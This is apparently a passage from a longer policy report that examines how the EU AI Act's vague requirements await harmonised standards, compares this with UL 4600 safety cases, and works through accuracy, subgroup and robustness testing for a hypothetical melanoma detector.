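Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, in 2020. The UN rules combine a safety argument with audits, tests and reporting to an authority, while UL 4600 is almost entirely about whether the argument is good enough. It prescribes no road test and sets no pass mark for the vehicle.

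Most of its text consists of prompts, which are topics the safety case has to deal with, such as failing sensors, machine learning, poor maintenance and people who misuse the car. The prompts differ in strength, much like MUST, SHOULD and MAY. The maker must address some of them, may skip others only if they can't apply to the design, and may skip still others if it explains why. Someone independent of the team that wrote the case assesses it. The maker also has to define measurements that would show if a claim turned out to be false once the car is in use, as in the school bus example.

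Under UL 4600, competent assessors should mostly agree on whether a safety case addresses a prompt about worn sensors, but they may well disagree on whether it does so adequately. The standard thus makes the coverage of the argument largely testable and leaves its quality to judgement.

Critics object that a safety case only moves the difficulty, because the assessor must then judge whether the maker's argument is convincing, with less time and less data than the maker had. The loss of a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, supports the objection. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. A large contractor had written its safety case, and an independent adviser had been hired to check it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. Those involved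 had assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long service record was safe, and they treated the document as paperwork.

Defenders of safety cases can answer that fixed tests involve judgement too. Someone chose an average man as the model for the crash test dummy, and airbag designers inherited that choice. In a safety case, the maker has to write down such choices for each product, so an assessor can challenge them. But this offers no protection if the assessor doesn't challenge them, as happened with the Nimrod. Reporting from service protects better, because it can reveal faults in an argument that everybody accepted. Authorities could also give the same safety case to several assessors separately to see how often they agree. W3C did not run this kind of check before adopting its criteria. With mutual recognition about to begin, the results would show how far one country can rely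 on another's approvals.

The United States may have to find another way, since the 1972 definition of "objective" rules out a verdict that rests on an expert's opinion of an argument. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that, under the 1998 treaty, each signatory is expected to start bringing all or part of the text into national law, and must give written reasons if it concludes that it cannot. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA is also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The agency plans to identify driving skills that it can assess with objective and repeatable tests, and its administrator expects the first federal standards for automated driving before the end of the Trump administration.

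Manufacturers could train their systems on any published scenario until they pass, much as they once tuned engines to the laboratory test cycle. NHTSA can make this harder while still measuring results with instruments. Its emergency braking standard already lets the tester pick any speed within a stated range. A driving test in which a child steps into the road near a bus could likewise vary the bus's position, the lighting and the moment the child steps out. Manufacturers would then have to prepare for the whole range, but only for the kinds of event NHTSA had included.

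## The EU AI Act's general requirements and its missing standards

American carmakers certify their own cars, but against tests that NHTSA has published. Under the EU's AI Act, most developers of high-risk AI systems will also assess their own systems, but against general requirements such as "an appropriate level of accuracy". European standards bodies were supposed to turn these requirements into checkable standards by April 2025. By November 2026 the European Commission had formally accepted one standard, which covers the developer's organisation rather than the AI system.

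The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems mainly by use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recognising faces, marking exams, screening job applicants and scoring credit. Other systems are high-risk because they are products that need an outside assessment under EU product law, such as lifts or medical devices, or because they help keep such products safe. The provider, which is the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, must meet the requirements before the system goes on the market.

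### Aims in the law, details in the standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, according to a February 2026 reply from the European Commission to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. The AI Act's essential requirements for high-risk AI systems are in Articles 9 to 15.

| Article | Wording that needs judgement | What an assessor can check with little judgement |
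|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" | The provider keeps records of its risk management |
| 10, data | Data are "relevant, sufficiently representative" | The provider has documented where the data came from |
| 11, technical documentation | The information is "clear and comprehensive" | The file contains every item on the Act's list |
| 12, record-keeping | Traceability is "appropriate to the intended purpose" | The system writes log entries automatically |
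| 13, transparency | Operation is "sufficiently transparent" | Instructions come with the system |
| 14, human oversight | People can "effectively" oversee the system | An operator can stop the system |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Each reaches "an appropriate level" | The instructions state accuracy figures |

ISO and IEC would reject nearly every requirement in the middle column as untestable. The requirements in the right-hand column are testable, but a system can have a log, a manual and a stop button and still mark exams unfairly.

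The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, and in most cases two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Before a standard gains legal effect, the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write it. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it, and the national standards bodies vote on it. The Commission then checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. From then on, a provider that applies the standard has a presumption of conformity. An annex to each standard lists which clauses cover which parts of the Act, and the presumption applies only to those parts.

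Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one has to show in some other way that its data or logs meet the Act's requirements. If a provider does follow one, an authority that believes the provider hasn't met the requirements has to make that case.

### What the Commission asked for

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a first request in May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, and replaced it in June 2025 to match the final law. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), reference C(2025) 3871, covers ten areas. Eight follow the articles in the table, with three for Article 15 and none for Article 11. The other two are the provider's quality management and conformity assessment.

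The Commission asked for test procedures, meaning "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance". ISO and IEC define a requirement in almost the same words. But the Commission qualified its request with "where applicable", and in the preceding sentence it accepted specifications based on technology, process or methodology with "an appropriate level of detail". A committee can therefore argue that criteria for a provider's records are enough to meet the request.

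The request also requires the committee to reflect the state of the art, which it defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. This definition probably matters little for log files, but it matters more for defences against attacks on AI models, where accepted practice may be years behind attackers' methods.

European Commission officials will judge the finished standards by a stricter checklist that they agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025. A main problem they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

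The preference for product requirements is hard to reconcile with the Act. Article 9 requires a risk management system, which is a process a company runs, so a standard for Article 9 has to contain process requirements. The current draft has clauses on management responsibilities and personnel competence.

### Acceptable risk at a level the provider chooses

That draft, prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The provider sets its own limit, estimates its system's risks, reduces them, and compares what remains with that limit. The draft includes a process for setting limits on each remaining risk and on all of them together, and annexes on fundamental rights and on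 the evidence behind the criteria.

Suppose two companies sell software for screening job applicants. One decides that its product may wrongly reject at most 2 per cent of qualified applicants, and the other chooses 8 per cent. Both test their products and stay within their limits. Out of 50,000 qualified applicants, the first may turn away up to 1,000 and the second up to 4,000. Auditors would readily agree that each company set a criterion and met it, even if 8 per cent were far too high.

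There are good reasons to leave a numerical threshold out of the standard. It has to serve exam marking, credit scoring and the control of a power grid, and no single figure would suit all of them. The Commission conceded in its request that standards cannot always consider each specific purpose. Some of the harms, such as discrimination, violate rights, and a committee of technical experts has no obvious mandate to decide how much of that is tolerable.

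The approach also has a precedent in ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. That standard contains nearly the same sentence about acceptable risk levels, and the AI draft borrows a definition from it. Device makers have worked this way for many years, but they have two safeguards that most AI providers will lack. For all but the simplest devices, a notified body (an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products) reviews the maker's work. Other standards also set numerical limits for particular hazards, such as the electric current that may leak into a patient.

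If a committee has no mandate to decide how much discrimination is tolerable, a company that profits from the software has even less of one. In Kaplow's account, published decisions can form a common rule, but the companies' choices will not, because each provider keeps its criteria in its own files, which authorities can request but competitors cannot see.

The committee could avoid some of this by setting limits for particular uses. The Commission's request allows such limits and specifically mentions biometric systems, which recognise or classify people by their bodies. Laboratories routinely measure the error rates of face recognition, so a ceiling on those rates is feasible. Even a fixed test without a ceiling would let buyers compare products. prEN 18228 is still a draft and may change in response to comments.

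### Who assesses under Article 43

Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for seven of the eight groups of uses in Annex III, including employment, education and credit. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the essential requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Nobody outside the company has to examine the system before it goes on sale. Authorities can demand the documents later, and fines for a large company can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

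An AI system inside a regulated product generally goes through the assessment for that product. According to a recital in the July 2026 amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), adding a high-risk AI system does not automatically require a notified body. If the law for the product lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer can still do so.

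The eighth group, biometrics, covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. For these systems, the available standards determine whether a provider may assess its own system.

| Situation of a biometric provider | Who assesses |
|---|---|
| Harmonised standards exist, and the provider applies them in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
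| Harmonised standards exist, but the provider applies only part of them or none | A notified body |
| The Commission has cited a standard with a restriction | A notified body, for the restricted part |
| No harmonised standards exist, but the provider applies common specifications written by the Commission | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Neither exists, or the provider does not apply the common specifications | A notified body |

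Suppose a company makes software that compares faces at stadium gates with a list of banned visitors, and plans to launch it in January 2028, a month after the rules start to apply. If the standards for the essential requirements are still missing, it needs a notified body. The standard on quality management doesn't help, because the choice depends on standards for the requirements on the system itself. The notified body examines the company's quality management and technical documentation. It can ask for the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if the company's are inadequate. Its certificate lasts at most four years, and a substantial change to the software requires a new assessment. (If the customer were a police force, a public authority would do the notified body's job.)

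If the Commission has cited a full set of standards by the time of the assessment and the company applies all of them, the company can do the assessment itself. As a hypothetical example, suppose a notified body costs 120,000 euros and takes six months, while an internal assessment costs 40,000 euros and takes two months. A company that changes its software substantially once a year needs four assessments in four years, so the standards would save it 320,000 euros in total and four months per assessment.

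The company could also launch before the rules apply. According to the European Parliament and Council, if at least one unit of a type and model is lawfully on the market by then, the provider can keep selling that model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Face recognition improves quickly, so few companies would want to keep the same design for long, but some may rush a product out to avoid the assessment.

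### When a standard replaces the outside assessor

Lawmakers let biometric providers that apply harmonised standards assess their own systems. This arrangement is sensible if the standards contain fixed tests, like the 150 kg clause for ladders, but harder to defend if they let each provider set its own limit.

In the stadium example, the company might decide that one false match per 1,000 visitors is acceptable. With 30,000 visitors, staff would wrongly stop about 30 people at every match, compared with 3 if the limit were one in 10,000. A notified body could ask why the company chose the looser limit. If the final version of prEN 18228 keeps the sentence in the draft, and the other standards are equally open, the company could apply them all and launch without anyone having to ask, even though the criterion would be no more precise.

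Review by a notified body does not guarantee compliance, though. Notified bodies apply the same general articles, and two of them might disagree about whether one false match in 1,000 is acceptable. The provider usually chooses the notified body and pays its fees. Authorities can challenge a system after launch, even if the provider followed a standard, but they first have to learn about the problem, and visitors who are wrongly stopped may not know that software was involved.

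The Commission could keep the outside check without rewriting prEN 18228 by citing the standard with a restriction on its clause about acceptable risk. Biometric providers could then assess the rest themselves but would still need a notified body for that part. The restriction would not add an outside check for providers in the other seven groups, who assess themselves whether or not standards exist.

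### Common specifications as a fallback

If standards don't arrive, Article 41 lets the Commission consult experts and adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications. Following them gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following harmonised standards. A provider that does not follow them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission may use this power only if no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time, and the standards bodies have refused a request, missed its deadline, or delivered something that departs from the request or deals inadequately with fundamental rights. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it has to withdraw the overlapping specifications.

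A missed deadline would thus have allowed the Commission to start writing common specifications, provided it expected no standard soon. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered inadequate standards. Guidance would help providers understand what the Commission expects, but it carries no presumption of conformity and would not let the stadium company assess itself.

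For the stadium company, a common specification could be better or worse than a standard. Officials could set a maximum false match rate and would be more accountable for the choice than a private committee. But they would need technical knowledge held mostly by companies with a stake in that rate.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation on standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the regulation would clarify the use of common specifications as a fallback, set clearer deadlines, and allow unfinished standards to support conformity in the meantime. The Commission expects to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states still have to examine the proposal.

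### The missed deadlines

The 2023 request set a deadline of 30 April 2025 for the standards. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and the replacement request of 23 June 2025 moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, leaving 69 days. The European Commission gave the two bodies two months from notification to submit an updated work plan, so the plan was due about a week before the standards.

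CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. One measure allows drafts to go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the comment stage, without the usual second vote. Skipping that vote saves months but removes a chance to catch unclear criteria.

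The Commission puts the average time to develop a standard at six years, so one requested in May 2023 would be ready in 2029. JTC 21 has been faster, since the risk management draft reached the comment stage within three years. The deadlines were much too short for a committee that needs consensus among national bodies and had to write requirements for a law whose final text appeared only in 2024.

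Lawmakers then postponed the rules. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved the text on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the main requirements for Annex III systems would have applied.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
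|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council gave the delayed standards as one reason for postponing the requirements, along with the late appointment of national authorities. They warned that without standards or guidance, authorities in different countries might interpret the requirements differently. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the requirements to its confirmation that standards or other support were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are not ready, unless lawmakers postpone them again.

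The first standard, EN 18286, appeared as the postponement took effect. It covers the quality management that Article 17 requires of providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal. In early December, the law firm Arthur Cox's newsletter *Horizon Scanner* (2026) still described it as the first harmonised standard for the Act. The standard gives no presumption of conformity with any of Articles 9 to 15, so the articles in the table still had no cited standard.

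In the middle of 2026, the standards on risk management, logging (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, 2026) and cybersecurity (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, 2026) were still drafts. Once each is published, the Commission must approve and cite it before it can help a provider, with less than a year left for Annex III systems.

### Two attempts to assess without standards

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (December 2025), Alessio Buscemi and colleagues tried to work directly from the law. They split the legal requirements into smaller parts, drawing on existing standards and recognised practice, and assigned each part an activity that could verify it. They sorted the activities by the kind of check and by the stage of the system's life or the component examined.

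The human oversight duty in Article 14 could be split into four questions: whether a stop control exists, whether it halts the system, whether the instructions explain it, and whether operators use it when they should. Assessors can answer the first by inspecting the system, the second by testing it, and the third by reading the instructions. The fourth needs an experiment with operators, and somebody has to decide how many failures are too many. Even if the system passes all four, assessors must still judge whether the oversight is "effective". Splitting a duty this way reduces the amount of judgement needed and shows assessors where it is still needed. W3C's drafters found much the same with text alternatives for web content.

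In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026), Gregor Autischer, Kerstin Waxnegger and Dominik Kowald assessed software that infers emotions from faces, using a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They examined two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. Their first version of the software represented some demographic groups poorly and was uncertain in its predictions. They used the catalogue to decide what to improve, and the second version was more accurate, treated groups more evenly and met the criteria for both dimensions.

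The exercise improved the software, which supports using even loosely worded criteria. It is weaker evidence that the system was good enough, because developers choose and justify their own target values under Fraunhofer's catalogue, as they do under prEN 18228, and the same people built the system, applied the criteria and judged the result. They did not claim legal compliance, and concluded that such a catalogue prepares a provider for the Act but cannot replace harmonised standards.

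Systems that infer emotions belong to the Act's biometric group, so without harmonised standards or common specifications their provider would need a notified body to assess them. The Act also bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools. Software for screening job applicants is in a different group, and its provider could assess itself with the Fraunhofer catalogue or any other reasonable method. That provider would have no presumption of conformity, and would have to persuade an authority that its chosen targets satisfied the Act.

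### Who can read the standards, and who writes them

A company that wants the presumption of conformity also has to buy the standard. iTeh Standards' catalogue page *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 for purchase and download, and the shop also sells the drafts on logging and cybersecurity. The risk management draft has a free sample, but it ends in the definitions, before the clause on setting criteria for acceptable risk.

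In a case brought by the group Public.Resource.Org, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The European Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards on request, but argues that drafts are different because they have no legal effect yet and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) notes that the October proposal would make certain standards that EU legislation refers to freely accessible.

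Free access after publication would come too late for a disability group or university that wants to measure how much auditors agree on a draft criterion, because it needs the full draft while the committee can still change it. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they may have to pay for a copy or read it under a national body's conditions.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate JTC 21, and asked for the affiliations of the committee's experts, the clients of its consultants and the minutes of its meetings. The Commission replied that seven of its officials attend as observers, but that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than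 half of the experts. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients, and a few well-funded experts may do much of the drafting.

In April 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the 2024 judgment had not settled whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November, she asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the standards organisations develop the AI standards, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act.

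## Testing a skin cancer detector for appropriate accuracy

Until the missing standards are available, anyone who assesses a high-risk AI system has to work from the wording of the Act. Article 15 requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) turns the accuracy requirement into an actual test, using the example of software that judges from a photograph whether a mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The provider has to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough.

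The software would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device that a notified body has to assess. EU medical device law and the AI Act both apply to such products (Manis, 2026, *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l’intelligenza artificiale*). In September the TÜV-Verband, an association of testing organisations with an interest in more testing, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a reform of the medical device rules could take these products out of the AI Act. As the law stands, Article 15 of the AI Act will apply to them from August 2028.

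In machine learning, accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. In its request for standards, the Commission uses the word more broadly, to mean how well a system performs the task its developers designed it for, and warns against confusing the two. The Act requires the provider's technical documentation to list the metrics, explain why they suit the particular system, and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people.

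### Three programs and three metrics

If 200 out of 100,000 moles are melanomas, a program that answers "benign" to every photograph correctly classifies 99,800 of them. It is 99.8 per cent accurate but finds no cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a real app with the same claimed accuracy. The app may be very good, but the accuracy figure alone cannot show that.

A more useful program finds 190 of the 200 melanomas, or 95 per cent, and clears 90 per cent of the harmless moles, which leaves 9,980 false alarms. Its accuracy is 90.0 per cent, and only 190 of its 10,170 alarms, or 1.9 per cent, are correct. If an authority decided that "appropriate" meant at least 95 per cent accuracy, this program would fail and the useless one would pass.

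These programs usually give each photograph a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a cut-off. With a higher cut-off, the same software might find only 70 per cent of the melanomas but clear 99 per cent of the harmless moles. In the table, the lower cut-off is the sensitive setting and the higher one is the selective setting.

| Program | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 score |
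|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 0 of 200 | 0 | **99.8%** | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sensitive setting | 190 of 200 | 9,980 | 90.0% | **92.5%** | 3.7% |
| Selective setting | 140 of 200 | 998 | 98.9% | 84.5% | **20.9%** |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas found and the share of harmless moles cleared, so the 99,800 harmless moles no longer swamp the 200 melanomas. The F1 score combines recall R (the share of melanomas found) with precision P (the share of alarms that are right):

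F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the sensitive setting this is 2 × 0.0187 × 0.95 / (0.0187 + 0.95), or 0.037. Researchers use all three metrics, and a different program scores best on each. A provider that may choose its own metric can therefore determine which program ranks first.

Another common metric, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole. It is a fair measure of how well the software tells the two apart, although it can mislead when one class is very rare. It can't help anyone choose between the sensitive and the selective setting, because both use the same scores and so have the same AUROC.

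### Weighing misses against false alarms

A missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm costs a worried patient an appointment and perhaps a small operation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe multiplying one kind of error by a factor U to reflect this difference. If one missed melanoma counts as much as U false alarms, the total harm is

false alarms + U × missed melanomas.

The total harm is 200U for the program that always answers "benign", 9,980 + 10U for the sensitive setting and 998 + 60U for the selective one. The program that always answers "benign" is the least harmful when U is below about 7, the selective setting when U is between 7 and about 180, and the sensitive setting when U is above 180. Using plain accuracy is equivalent to setting U at 1, which hardly any patient would accept.

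The F score has an adjustable version in which a higher value of the parameter β gives recall more weight. In this example, the sensitive setting scores higher than the selective one only when β exceeds about 11. Few people who had decided that a missed melanoma is worth 200 false alarms would guess that they needed so high a β. An auditor who finds "β = 2" in the documentation would have just as much trouble working out how many false alarms the provider thought a missed melanoma was worth. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the metrics separately, as the Act already requires for different groups of people.

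They also raise an objection to U itself. Using it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, and some philosophers deny that the two are comparable. But a provider has to choose some cut-off. A provider that sells the selective setting when it could have sold the sensitive one is acting as if a missed melanoma were less bad than 180 false alarms, whether or not it has calculated this. A standard could require providers to publish that implied figure. Assessors could recompute it from the test results, and doctors and patients could say whether they agree with it.

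### What the evidence costs

Suppose a detector is required to find at least 95 per cent of melanomas. Testing it on 59 melanomas without a miss is enough to show that it does, at 95 per cent confidence. The arithmetic is the same as for the ladders. Because melanomas are rare, a random sample would need about 29,500 moles to include 59 of them.

Even this test would reject many good programs. A program that detects 98 per cent of melanomas would detect all 59 only about 30 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁹). A fairer test with the same confidence uses 181 melanomas and allows four misses, and the same program would pass it about 70 per cent of the time. Collecting 181 melanomas would take about 90,500 random moles.

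The test also needs a correct diagnosis for every mole. Doctors confirm a melanoma by examining the tissue, and nobody is going to remove tens of thousands of harmless moles to test software. A provider will more likely take its melanomas from hospital archives and add a manageable number of harmless moles. This is much cheaper, but the archives leave out the melanomas that doctors overlooked, which are the cases where a detector would help most.

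The mix also changes some of the scores. With 200 melanomas and 2,000 harmless moles, the sensitive setting still finds 190 melanomas and clears 90 per cent of the harmless moles, but it raises only 200 false alarms. Nearly half of its alarms (190 of 390) are right, compared with 1.9 per cent in the full population. A clinic that read "49 per cent precision" in the instructions could therefore expect far too many of its alarms to be right. A standard can prevent this by requiring providers to recalculate precision for the population in which people will use the software.

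If photographs of the same patient appear in both the training data and the test data, the test partly measures how well the software recognizes that patient. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest dividing the data by patient, which gives a better idea of performance on new patients. Repeated photographs also provide less evidence, so 59 photographs of 20 people's melanomas are weaker evidence than one photograph from each of 59 people.

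Testers usually estimate the uncertainty of a score by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many new test sets at random from the original one and records how much the score varies. This is misleading if the program found all 59 melanomas, because it also finds all of them in every redrawn set. Bootstrapping then gives a recall of 100 per cent with no uncertainty, although the data only rule out values below about 95 per cent. A test clause that requires "a confidence interval" without naming the method would allow this result.

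### Subgroups

A program with high overall recall can still work badly for one group of patients. The 200 melanomas might include 180 from patients with light skin, of which the program finds 177, and 20 from patients with dark skin, of which it finds 13. Overall recall is then 95 per cent, but it is 98 per cent for patients with light skin and 65 per cent for patients with dark skin. With only 20 cases, the true figure for dark skin could be anywhere from about 41 to 85 per cent.

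Dividing patients by sex, three age bands and three skin tones produces 18 groups. Showing 95 per cent recall in each takes 18 × 59 = 1,062 melanomas, or 531,000 random moles if one mole in 500 were a melanoma in every group. Melanoma is much rarer in dark skin. If one mole in 5,000 were a melanoma in some group, that group alone would need 295,000 moles. A program that finds 99 per cent of melanomas in every group would have only about a one in 43,000 chance of completing all 18 tests without a miss.

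A committee could require a lower detection rate in each group. Finding all of 14 melanomas is enough to show that a program detects at least 80 per cent of them, and this test would have exposed the program in the example. The committee could also test fewer groups, but then it has to decide whose results matter most. Test sets often match the population on each property separately, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this can hide gaps in the combinations. For example, a set of 100 patients can have the right numbers of women and black patients but no black women.

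### How good is good enough

If the threshold is set by comparing the program with doctors, it depends on which doctors and on what the program is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everybody else sees a specialist only if a general practitioner (GP) finds a suspicious mole. A program that replaces the dermatologists' checks would have to do better than they do, while one that supplements visits to the GP could be useful with a lower score.

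In an invented example, if GPs find 120 of the 200 melanomas and refer 3,000 harmless moles, the selective setting finds more melanomas and refers fewer harmless moles than they do. If dermatologists find 180 melanomas and refer 4,000 harmless moles, the selective setting finds 40 fewer melanomas than they do. The sensitive setting finds 10 more than the dermatologists but refers about two and a half times as many harmless moles, so whether it is "better" than them again depends on U.

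The standard must also specify how to treat uncertainty. A program that found 190 of 200 melanomas has a measured recall of 95 per cent, but its true recall could be as low as 91 per cent. It passes if the threshold applies to the measured recall, but fails if the threshold applies to the lowest value that the data support.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work because high-risk uses vary so much. This doesn't rule out a threshold for one use in one role, and their hospital example comes close to defining two such thresholds. They doubt that even task-specific standards will contain such figures, because European standards committees usually avoid questions of value. That is a good reason to have another body, such as a health authority, choose the figure, though the committee could still write the test.

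### Robustness of what, and to what

A skin cancer detector that passes in the laboratory may fail on a cheap phone in bad light. Article 15's robustness requirement covers this, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the requirement means little until somebody specifies which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). According to the paper, both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

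They compare two published studies of software that detects disease in medical images. Both systems are convolutional neural networks, a type of model common in image recognition.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Slides of stained tissue | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | The University of Aachen, Germany | The same hospital, and a US collection |
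| Disturbance | Six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths | A different population |
| Measure | AUROC before and after, and the share of attacks that succeeded | AUROC before and after |

The attacks in the kidney study alter an image slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make the system give a wrong answer. Tamponi and colleagues consider such tampering a plausible risk in digital pathology, whereas the main worry for the X-ray system is that patients elsewhere differ from those in Shenzhen.

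The two research teams ran different tests, but that doesn't show that the two systems need different tests. The kidney classifier also moved from one collection of images to another, so a change of population could affect it too. Somebody might well tamper with a chest X-ray, for example to hide tuberculosis from an immigration officer. A general standard could list both population changes and tampering and let a provider skip one only with a reason, much as UL 4600 does with its prompts for self-driving cars. That would cover both classifiers without a separate standard for either. Tamponi and colleagues have a stronger case on the details, such as how strong an attack to simulate and how large a drop in accuracy to tolerate.

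The question "robustness of what" is at least as important for the mole program. A new phone camera might make every photograph slightly darker and lower every score by about the same amount. The melanomas would still score higher than the harmless moles as often as before, so the AUROC, the measure both studies used, would not change. With a fixed cut-off, however, the program could shift from the sensitive setting to the selective one and miss 60 melanomas instead of 10. Its accuracy would nevertheless rise from 90.0 to 98.9 per cent, so a robustness test based on accuracy would show an improvement.

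A useful robustness clause for this program would require measuring recall and false alarms at the cut-off used in the version the provider sells. This testing could be expensive, because a laboratory that photographs different patients with each of the two cameras needs about 2,200 melanomas per camera to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in recall from 95 to 93 per cent. Photographing the same moles with both cameras requires fewer, because differences between patients then don't affect the comparison.

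### General standards, sector standards and a repository

Tamponi and colleagues propose three layers. Horizontal standards, which cover all AI systems, would set shared principles, terms and minimum evidence. Sector standards would identify the risks in a field such as medical imaging and list the relevant disturbances, with their causes and remedies. A repository would collect recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, along with controlled test environments run by national authorities. The European standards organisations would maintain the repository, and providers could propose new methods and report their experiences. These contributions would be advisory until the organisations formally adopted them.

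They contrast this with the view of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 JRC policy brief, expects a small number of standards to contain the core requirements, applicable across sectors as far as possible, with additions for particular sectors "when necessary". It accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. They would mainly have to ensure that the provider's choices are demonstrably appropriate. The JRC also wants the requirements to be clear and prescriptive. Tamponi and colleagues call this combination of generic and context-sensitive requirements "hardly feasible".

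The mole example suggests that it is partly feasible to write requirements that are both testable and general. The table sorts possible clauses for each of the four choices by whether they need knowledge of skin cancer.

| Choice | Clause that works for any classifier | Clause that needs a sector standard |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Report each kind of error separately, and use a metric on which the system beats a program that always gives the commonest answer | Report melanomas missed and harmless moles referred |
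| Balance | State how many false alarms the provider accepts to avoid one miss | Set that number at 200 or more |
| Data | Keep each person's data in either the training set or the test set | Test on at least 181 melanomas, including 14 from each skin tone |
| Threshold | Show that the lowest value the data support meets the provider's declared threshold | Find at least 95 per cent of melanomas |

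The clauses in the middle column are testable, and they would have ruled out the program that always answers "benign". They would also help auditors of software for detecting fraud or screening job applicants. But the JRC's approach leaves the most important number to the provider, who could satisfy all of these clauses with a declared threshold of 60 per cent unless the right-hand column also applied.

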